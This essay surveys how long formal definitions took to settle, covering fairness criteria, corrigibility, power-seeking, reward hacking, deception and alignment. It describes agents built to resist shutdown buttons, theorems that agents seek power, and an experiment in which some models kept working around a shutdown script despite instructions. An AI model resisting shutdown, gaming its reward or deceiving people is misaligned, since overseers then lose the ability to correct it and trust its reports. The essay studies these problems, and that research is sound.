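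Later in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro argued for separation, which they called equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and that the same holds for people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay, and is the same as Cole's 1973 criterion. Unlike statistical parity, both allow a perfect predictor even if one group repays more often than the other. Hardt and colleagues also showed how to adjust an existing predictor to meet either criterion, if necessary by using different cut-off scores for different groups.

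### Why the criteria conflict

COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova proved this from four quantities that describe how a risk rating works in a group:

- the base rate p, which is the proportion of the group who reoffend;
- the precision, which is the proportion of those rated high-risk who reoffend;
- the miss rate, which is the proportion of reoffenders rated low-risk;
- the false-positive rate, which is the proportion of non-reoffenders rated high-risk.

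The first three determine the fourth:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a rating has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The product of the last two factors is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups.

1. In the first group 500 people reoffend, and the rating catches 400 of them. With a precision of 0.8, it must rate 500 people high-risk in all, so 100 of them do not reoffend. That is 20% of the 500 non-reoffenders.
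2. In the second group 200 people reoffend, and the rating catches 160. It rates 200 people high-risk, and 40 of them do not reoffend. That is 5% of the 800 non-reoffenders.

A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group, although the rating is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. Lowering the first group's false-positive rate to 5% at the same precision would mean missing 80% of its reoffenders. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable with equal precision.

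Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a similar result for scores that are themselves probabilities. They considered three conditions. Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% should reoffend (calibration). The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders (balance). The conflict follows in a few lines. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

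p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

Balance makes x and y the same for both groups. If x is above 0, the equation gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), so the groups must have the same base rate. If x is 0, y must be 1, so every prediction is perfect. Except in these two cases, no scores can meet all three conditions. Approximate versions of the conditions also conflict, and the result applies equally to human judges.

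The two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are the ones Darlington found in 1971. Nobody expects perfect prediction, and base rates often differ, so someone has to choose which fairness criteria to satisfy. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova described fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Attempts to avoid the choice

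The criteria in the table use only a person's group, rating and outcome. Hardt and colleagues proved that such criteria can't always distinguish a situation people would judge fair from one they would judge unfair, because the two can have identical statistics. They accepted this limit because going further would require assumptions about causes.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) makes those assumptions. It defines a prediction about a person as fair if the prediction would have been the same, or have had the same probabilities, had that person belonged to a different group. The comparison changes the person's group and anything that group membership affects, and keeps everything else the same.

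Their example is an insurer who charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A price based only on colour is unfair to them, although it ignores race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, because the formula can then separate the part of the preference for red that comes from aggression.

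This also avoids the impossibility results. If one group defaults on loans more often because prejudiced employers refuse to hire its members, Kusner and colleagues say that a lender should predict only the part of default that group membership does not cause. That part is unrelated to the group, so the base rates no longer differ and the conflict disappears. However, the lender predicts less accurately who will repay. The method also depends on having the right causal model, and the result of Hardt and colleagues implies that statistics on groups, ratings and outcomes are not enough to determine which model is right. People who disagree about fairness may well disagree about the causes too.

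Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, instead favored calibration and made it stricter. They were not convinced that unequal error rates show discrimination. Suppose that a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, but they violate balance because the first city's dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's.

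They did find ordinary calibration too weak. If 40% of a poor community would repay a loan, a bank can give every member a score of 0.4. The score is calibrated, but the bank then turns away people who are almost certain to repay. Calibration within every possible subgroup would require perfect predictions. Multicalibration requires only approximate calibration, and only within sufficiently large subgroups that a chosen class of computations can identify, for example by combining four facts about a person. Much as in cryptography, a limit on computation makes an impossible requirement achievable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that any predictor can be adjusted to meet the definition without losing accuracy. However, the definition addresses only bias that arises in learning from the data. If police arrest people more often in some neighbourhoods for the same behaviour, a multicalibrated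 score will reproduce that difference.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have largely stopped looking for one definition that everyone should use. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) concludes from the conflicts between criteria that choosing one is a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which tabulates the existing definitions, argues that fairness is a property of a system together with its social setting. Technical work on the definitions also continues. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends them beyond yes/no decisions about two groups.

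On one view, fairness should have several formal definitions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that fairness has more than one meaning and that no measure can replace a judgement about which measure to use. The COMPAS case supports this. A judge needs a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant (sufficiency), while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk (separation). Both concerns are reasonable, and a single definition would have to ignore one of them. The best choice also varies with the task. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. This view fits Carnap's account of explication, which allows several exact concepts to replace one vague one.

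The drawback is that whoever builds a system can choose the definition it meets. The *Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes a hypothetical company that tells a judge it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The proof might be correct, but the algorithm would still violate the other main definitions. An encryption company couldn't do the same with a weak cipher, because cryptographers agree on which definition to require. Hutchinson and Mitchell think that work on fairness in testing faded partly because nobody could say when to prefer one criterion to another. People still don't agree on when each definition should apply to decisions about people, which makes the definitions much less useful.

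### Dates and drafts

| | Scheduling | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1966 | 1966 |
| First formal attempt | 1980 | 1966 |
| Lasting definition | 1981 | none by December 2026 |
| Acceptance | 1986 | none by December 2026 |
| Years from start to lasting definition | 15 | at least 60 |
| Years from start to acceptance | 20 | at least 60 |

For scheduling, the wait starts with Knuth's comment, which *Keep it Fair* (2017) still cites. If his comment is excluded on the grounds that he wanted a better program rather than a definition, the wait starts in 1980 with *On the Temporal Analysis of Fairness*, by Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, and lasts one year. Acceptance is dated from Nissim Francez's *Fairness*, the first book on the subject. That date may be slightly early, since two years later Francez himself was among those who complained of a confusing variety of notions.

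Weak and strong fairness are not equivalent, so they count as a lasting definition only in a looser sense than Turing's machines do. But every strongly fair run is also weakly fair, so a scheduler can satisfy both, and programmers can choose the one they need. Satisfying one definition of a fair decision usually means violating another, so the second history counts as unfinished. Counted from the revival in 2011, the wait so far is 15 years. Someone who thinks several definitions are the right outcome would date the lasting ones to 1976, when versions of all three families existed, and put the wait at ten years.

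Scheduling has no broken drafts, although a generous count would include impartiality, which Lehmann and colleagues offered only as a first approximation and replaced in the same paper. Decisions about people have one, fairness through unawareness, which was too weak. Statistical parity and ordinary calibration would bring the count to three, since specialists have also found them too weak, but both remain in use. The sixteen criteria from the testing debate are mostly rivals rather than broken drafts. A historian writing in 1990 would probably have listed them as abandoned, but researchers have since reinvented several of them.

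## Attempts to define alignment and its parts

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern concern back at least that far. Wiener did not ask for a definition, and the search for exact statements began about fifty years later, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California.

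In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, used the history of causation to describe how he expected work on alignment to develop. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote programs that find them in seconds. Muehlhauser thought the parts of "Friendly AI", an older name for the goal of alignment, were at various stages of the same path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example of this difficulty was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting observations that some able thinkers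 had mistaken for a complete theory of learning from experience.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein did not think anyone could yet say exactly what this meant, and compared the situation to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description made clear what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for aligned systems, and suggested starting with the parts of the problem that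 researchers could already work on. They also pointed out that one existing learning method treats the learner as separate from the world it learns about, whereas a real computer is part of that world.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets its developers correct it or switch it off. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a formal analysis of the idea in October of that year, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, presented it at a conference three months later. They considered an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, under which the agent

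1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent this,
3. has no incentive to cause it,
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious rule scores outcomes by the normal goal, Uₙ, if nobody presses the button and by a shutdown goal, Uₛ, if somebody does, which gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If it expects a lower score from shutting down, it will try to prevent the button from being used. If it expects a higher one, it may deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

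Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to such an event, in his case the detonation of explosives that would destroy it. Soares and colleagues adapted the technique by adding a correction to the shutdown score. If a is the agent's first action and E stands for an expected value, the correction is

f(a) = E[Uₙ if nobody presses, given a] − E[Uₛ if somebody presses, given a].

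The agent now expects the same score either way, so it will give up nothing to change the chance that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved this, and then showed that the rule still fails in two ways:

- Suppose the agent writes software for construction machinery. Its expected score depends only on Uₙ in the case where nobody presses the button, so it will not accept even the smallest cost to make the machines obey the button. This violates the fourth requirement.
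- Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the first term of the correction rises to 10, and the agent expects that score even if it gets shut down. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

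They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault, but the first seemed to come from the balancing itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead considers an agent that knows it may be wrong about what people want. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the user blocks the action only when it is bad, the average is 6. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that this agent's deference depends on its programmers specifying its initial beliefs and reward correctly, whereas a shutdown button should work even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere. Soares and colleagues had given an example of such a mistake.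 An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and learn the answer from people, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

Elliott Thornley proposed giving the agent preferences only between histories of the same length, so it never weighs a longer life against a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose each possible length about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent continues to choose the length at random however many coins a longer game offers. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that an agent that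 plans for each length separately treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five requirements in every environment that has an action replacing all later rewards with a larger constant. Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that doing the task well can never make up for a failure of safety. In a game with a single step, the best policy is then always to wait for the human's decision. This is not very surprising, since the first score directly rewards waiting and penalises everything else. Nayebi also defines truthfulness exactly. Each message has a set of situations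 in which it is true, and the agent loses points if the actual situation lies outside the set for any of its messages, so a true but misleading message is not penalised.

Hudson's own definition calls an agent's goal corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal would survive every official update would never change which actions are best. Suppose that reaching a target earns 10 points, that the direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown, and that a detour to a button that disables shutdowns loses 1 point. For an agent that cannot refuse a shutdown, the direct route earns 5 points on average and the detour earns 9, so the agent takes the detour. It would go straight to the target if its goal were guaranteed to survive, so the goal is not corrigible.

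Hudson repairs such goals by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, scoring each action as if the agent had refused, and adding a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Repaired goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

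The agent now takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It receives each score as soon as it chooses an action and ignores later ones, so it has no future rewards to protect. Hudson proved that the method works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before the first update signal. However, it does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so. Read literally, the definition also seems too weak. It admits a goal that rewards pressing the disabling button for its own sake, because an agent with that goal would act the same way if its survival were guaranteed.

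The concept is also still changing. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) introduces the term "structural incorrigibility" for a system that has modified itself until it can no longer learn from correction, even though it has no motive to resist. The five requirements of 2015 do not mention this case. Researchers disagree on how hard corrigibility is to achieve. Paul Christiano has argued that a system trained to defer to people will tend to correct its own remaining errors, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds no result that settles whether he is right.

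### Power-seeking

The worry about shutdown comes from a more general claim, that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues made this exact in 2021. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose each possible final state has a reward between 0 and 1, chosen at random. An agent that has shut down has only one final state, and its power is 1/2, the average reward there. An agent that can still choose among three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with suitable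 symmetries, most reward functions make it best to go where more options remain.

Nobody chooses the goals of a trained system at random, so this result does not directly predict what such a system will do. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend it to trained agents. They assumed, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. If one of these functions makes the agent shut down in a new situation, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for some other unfamiliar state that the agent can keep returning to produces a function that fits the training equally well. When later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones, this new function makes the agent avoid shutdown. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

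Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake just because it is a new kind of animal, and current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. He makes a related objection to Thornley's theorem that an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. In the theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request would give it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and would give an agent that cares about people's wishes a further reason to comply. An agent that does not care about those wishes would be unmoved by the request, but Thorstad replies that anyone who expects such an agent has to argue for that separately. These objections concern only what Turner's definition implies about the systems people build, not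 the definition itself.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) builds on the idea of an agent that does not resist shutdown. It discusses an earlier design in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. That agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it is safe but useless.

### Reward hacking, agency and deception

An AI system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its developers chose but badly on what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects could empty its bag on the floor and collect the same dust again. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a pair of reward functions, one true and one a proxy, as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

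Almost every pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards in all situations, each weighted by how often the policy leads there, with later visits counting for less. If the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, some change of policy will raise the proxy total and lower the true one, unless the two totals rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. The definition is clear, but it does not distinguish a slight loss from a disaster. Großmann cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which optimising a proxy improved the true result at first and worsened it only when they optimised harder.

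These definitions assume an agent with a goal. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Whether a thermostat fits this definition depends on whether its design process counts as part of the system. If connected to a cooler instead of a heater, a thermostat would still switch at the same temperatures, but its designer would have built it differently for a cooler. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues treated pursuing a goal as a matter of degree. They measured how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

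Deception also involves belief and intention. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 that one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the first agent does not believe it. They defined the mental terms by behaviour, so that they can apply to programs:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that it is false.
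- An agent intends an effect if, were the effect certain to happen anyway, some other policy would serve the agent just as well.

Suppose a sales program says that a damaged car has never been in an accident. The program would gain nothing by saying this if buyers were certain to believe it anyway, so under Ward's definition it intends them to believe it. A true statement meant to mislead also counts as deception, although Nayebi's definition of truthfulness allows it. Applying Ward's definition requires knowing how the system would act if it had observed something else, which is hard to establish for a large language model.

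### Alignment as a whole

A formal statement that circulated among alignment researchers in 2018 defines an AI system A as aligned with a person H if, for any two choices x and y, A likes y at least as much as x whenever H does. If H is indifferent between x and y, the condition applies in both directions, so A must be indifferent too, even though the definition was supposed to leave A free to have its own preferences in such cases. Requiring A to share only H's strict preferences fixes this. People with inconsistent preferences and groups that disagree are harder to deal with. A later version stopped assuming consistent preferences and added that H must know enough about A to see that the two agree, but it assumed that any general AI is conscious.

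In 2024 David Dalrymple, Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others described "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The specification is easy to write for a narrow task, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature, but for a general assistant it would have to include much of the missing definition of alignment.

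Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, deliberately leaves the same gap open. A system is aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ on a scale from 0 to 1, where the score can be any exact function of how the system responds to its inputs. Agarwal argues that no verifier can pass all aligned systems, pass no others and finish in a reasonable time. For example, suppose each system answers 0 to every number from 0 up to θ and 1 to every number from θ to 1, and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a finite set of tests with no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them. A verifier that could read θ directly could distinguish them, so this part of the argument applies only to verifiers that observe behaviour. The other part rests on worst-case results about how hard it is to analyse the systems themselves.

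In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) borrow the method that produced semantic security. They define two games. One tests whether an AI system behaves as it should when nobody interferes, and the other tests whether it still does so against an adversary with stated powers, such as seeing the model or tampering with its training data. In both, a condition φ determines whether a result is acceptable. φ can combine a condition for helpfulness, φ₁, with one for harmlessness, φ₂, so that designers can work on each separately. But Villa and colleagues assume that φ is given, and write that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for AI systems this general. A developer could therefore choose a φ that accepts false statements, and a system that made them would meet its objectives. In the encryption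 game, by contrast, a coin toss decides which message is encrypted, so anyone can check whether the adversary guessed correctly without judging the messages' value.

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security, met the same difficulty with alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says of "aligning with human values", "I don't even know what that means". Human values seem to her a moving target.

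Großmann separates three difficulties in defining alignment. The first is choosing the target, which could be people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. The second is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The third is that the target may shift, partly because AI systems influence what people value. Judging systems by their results does not avoid these problems. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would probably have considered this aligned, but if transformers later caused great harm, the AI would count as misaligned in retrospect under a definition based on results. Großmann also discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and replies that one must then define a fair process. As with fairness in decisions about people, the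 best outcome may be several definitions for different purposes.

### Whether safety depends on a definition

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice has often come before theory, but thought that order was too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives. They argued that testing alone could not justify confidence, because a very capable system might find plans its developers had never imagined. They also opposed leaving the question to AI systems, because they thought it was risky to delegate a task before knowing exactly what it is. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wrote that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project.

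Most developers have trained and tested systems instead. Hudson thinks this has largely worked so far, because training usually corrects major problems before release and developers fix rarer ones later. But later fixes work only if the system accepts them or cannot resist them, so Hudson wants a definition of corrigibility.

Researchers can test for resistance without a general definition, but it may be unclear what they have found. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models did so in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers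 at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. A model that works around the script may be protecting itself, or it may just be following its original instruction to finish the problems. Counting how often this happens doesn't show which explanation is right, and anyone defining resistance would have to decide whether to include both.

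Better experiments can reduce this ambiguity. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds shutdown requests to recordings of AI agents at work, taken from existing tests and developers' sessions. Researchers can then vary the task and when the request comes, and use new material that is less likely to be in the models' training data.

A third group holds that a formal definition could make matters worse. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, argues that ordinary usage fixes the meaning of "alignment", and that a superintelligent system could infer it from human writing and recordings more reliably than any person could. A rigid definition might contain loopholes or miss the intention behind the word. The students' definitions of secure encryption that Katz and Lindell collected show that this danger is real, but cryptographers found those loopholes because the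 definitions were exact enough to test. Negozio's plan relies on several isolated superintelligences to judge one another's proofs of alignment, and on a conjecture that sufficiently intelligent agents come to agree. If ordinary usage supports several meanings, the plan accepts a proof under any of them, so a system could qualify under the easiest one.

### Dates and drafts

| | Alignment as a whole | Corrigibility |
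|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 2014 | 2014 |
| First formal attempt | 2018 | 2014 |
| Lasting definition | none by December 2026 | none by December 2026 |
| Acceptance | none by December 2026 | none by December 2026 |
| Years from start so far | at least 12 | at least 12 |

For alignment as a whole, the wait starts with the agenda in which MIRI named the property and asked for a formal account of it. Counting from Muehlhauser's essay would make the starting date one year earlier. Counting from Wiener's warning would make the wait 66 years, but would include decades when hardly anyone was looking for a definition. For corrigibility, counting Armstrong's paper would move both the starting date and the first attempt at a definition to 2010, making the wait 16 years.

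Two draft definitions have failed so far. Utility indifference was too weak, because it let an agent build machines that ignore the shutdown button. The 2018 preference statement was too strong, because it ruled out harmless preferences of the system's own. A more generous count would be four, including the off-switch game and Thornley's same-length preferences, which researchers are still developing despite known faults. Neither count includes the definitions of power and reward hacking, because the disputes are about what follows from those definitions. The count is provisional, because several other proposals are less than two years old and few people have had time to look for flaws in them.

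## How many years and how many drafts the cases took

The six concepts have eight histories, because fairness and agreement among computers each have two. Several starting dates are disputable, and for these the table gives a broad start (the earliest defensible year) and a narrow start (usually the year the question took its final form). The brackets show how stricter or more generous rules would change the number of broken drafts.

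| Concept | Start (broad / narrow) | Lasting definition | Years to definition | Years to acceptance | Broken drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | 1900 / 1928 | 1936 | 36 / 8 | 48 / 20 | 1 (up to 3) |
| Random sequences | 1919 | 1966 | 47 | 68 | 3 (or 2) |
| Agreement: faults | 1977 | 1980 | 3 | 5 | 0 (or 1) |
| Agreement: timing | 1983 | 1988 | 5 | 24 | 0 (or 1) |
| Secure encryption | 1949 / 1976 | 1984 | 35 / 8 | 46 / 19 | 2 (or 3) |
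| Privacy in statistics | 1977 | 2006 | 29 | 32, theorists only | 4 (3 to 5) |
| Fairness in scheduling | 1966 / 1980 | 1981 | 15 / 1 | 20 / 6 | 0 (or 1) |
| Fairness in decisions | 1966 / 2011 | none | over 60 / over 15 | over 60 / over 15 | 1 (up to 3) |

The median number of broken drafts is one, or three under the most generous counting rules. The dates of the lasting definitions are uncertain by only a few years. For example, *Psst—It's The Definition* dates Goldwasser and Micali's first paper on encryption to 1981 and mentions an article that dates the achievement to 1983, while the table uses 1984. The starting dates are much less certain, since two defensible choices can be decades apart.

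### A median when one wait has not ended

We can't average these waits because one of them is still going on, and counting it as if it ended today would make the typical wait look too short. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Intro Survival* (Brown, 2019) gives a teaching example in which researchers lose touch with one of six patients early in a trial, so they know only that the patient survived at least until then.

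Kaplan and Meier published the usual solution in 1958. Their method sorts the waits by length. At each length where some case finished, it counts the cases still waiting just before, n, and the cases that finished, d. The fraction that remained unfinished is (n − d)/n. Multiplying these fractions up to a given number of years gives the estimated proportion of cases still unfinished after that time. An unfinished case never lowers the estimate itself, but it leaves the group once its known wait ends, so each later finish lowers the estimate by more.

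With narrow starts, the calculation runs as follows:

| Years waited | Still waiting | Finish | Proportion without a definition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 38% |
| 15 | 3 | 0 (fair decisions leave the group) | 38% |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 47 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The median wait is 8 years, the shortest wait after which no more than half the cases remain. The last row shows zero only because the longest wait in this group happens to have ended, so it does not show that every concept gets a definition within 47 years. With broad starts, the longest wait is the unfinished one, so the proportion remaining never falls below one in eight.

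The method assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as the other cases that had waited as long. StatsDirect's *Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimates* warns that nobody can test this assumption. It is doubtful for fair decisions, a case still unfinished after 15 years. The method gives this case the same chances as privacy and randomness had at that point, but mathematicians have proved that the main criteria for fair decisions conflict.

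Eight cases are also very few. If they were a random sample of all concepts that ever needed a definition, each would have an even chance of falling on either side of the true median, and the chance that at most one fell on a given side would be 9 in 256. That would give about 93% confidence that the true median lies between the second-shortest and second-longest waits, which are 5 and 47 years with broad starts.

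### How far the answer depends on the starting date

If exactly half the cases remain unfinished throughout a range of years, any number of years in that range is a median, so the table gives both ends. The second row counts each of the six concepts once, using the fault model to represent agreement and decisions about people to represent fairness.

| | Narrow starts | Broad starts |
|---|---|---|
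| Years to definition, eight histories | 8 | 29 to 35 |
| Years to definition, six concepts | 8 to 29 | 35 to 36 |
| Years to acceptance, eight histories | 20 | 32 to 46 |

Computability and encryption account for most of the gap. Measuring only those two from their narrow starts lowers the median for the eight histories from 29–35 years to 8–15 years.

Neither column is right for every case. For computability, Hilbert's 1917 lecture is a better start than 1900. For encryption, the narrow start is better, because Shannon answered his own 1949 question in the same paper. For fair decisions, the broad start is better, because an exact definition already existed in 1966. The median is 15 to 19 years if computability starts in 1917, encryption in 1976 and both kinds of fairness in 1966. These dates seem the most reasonable, though they rest on three or four judgements that another historian could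 make differently.

### Five further cases

A few more concepts give a rough check on whether the original choice was unusual.

| Concept | Start | Lasting definition | Years | Broken drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible computation (polynomial time) | 1950s or 1965 | 1965 | about 15, or 0 | 0 |
| Learnability | 1967 | 1984 | 17 | 0 (or 1) |
| Zero knowledge | 1985 | 1985, soon repaired | a few at most | 1 |
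| Memory models for programming languages | 1996 | none | over 30 | 1 (up to 3) |
| Actual causation | 1973 or 2001 | none | over 53, or over 25 | at least 2 |

Adding these to the eight histories leaves the median at 8 years with narrow starts and puts it at 29 with broad ones.

**Polynomial time.** In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed that a problem is feasible if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists now widely accept this proposal, partly because the choice of machine hardly matters. A Turing machine can simulate a more realistic computer with at most a cubic increase in time. Theorists accept the proposal despite some absurd consequences, such as counting a program that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps per letter of input as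 feasible.

**Learnability.** In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked which rules a machine can identify from examples. As *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) explains, he required the learner to find the rule exactly and set no limit on time or the number of examples. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition requires only that the learner probably come close. If the rule is a hidden rectangle and the examples are points labeled as inside or outside it, the learner's rectangle may misclassify a small proportion ε of points, and the learner may fail with a small probability δ. A workshop on Valiant's theory met four years after his definition. Gold's definition counts as a rival, since people still work on it.

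Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced **zero knowledge** and defined it in the same paper. Their definition did not cover a cheating verifier who already has information from elsewhere, so later researchers strengthened it.

**Memory models.** A memory model states which values a program may read when several parts of it share memory. It is needed because processors and compilers reorder instructions. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (Su and Colvin, 2025) gives the example of a process that writes some data and then sets a flag to signal that the data is ready. The processor may set the flag before writing the data, and a second process that relies on the flag then reads the old data.

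Java's first memory model, written in prose, appeared in 1996. *Programming Language Memory Models* recounts that by 1999 researchers had found it too weak, because setting a flag to signal that data was ready did not guarantee that another thread would see the data, and also too strong, because a rule about the order of reads prohibited a basic optimisation that most compilers use. A replacement followed in 2004, after "five years of spirited debate", and C and C++ adopted their own model in 2011. The 2004 and 2011 models are still in use, and both have known faults. Suppose x and y start at 0, one process copies x to y, and another copies y to x. No real machine would ever set them to 42, but the simplest rules allow it, because each process could have got the 42 from the other.

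Forbidding such circles is hard because some dependencies are only apparent. If a program reads x, multiplies it by 0 and stores the result in y, the stored value doesn't depend on x, and a compiler may take advantage of that. For this reason, *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) leaves the rule against such values out of its formal model of a graphics processor. It reports that another new model offers only an informal assurance about them.

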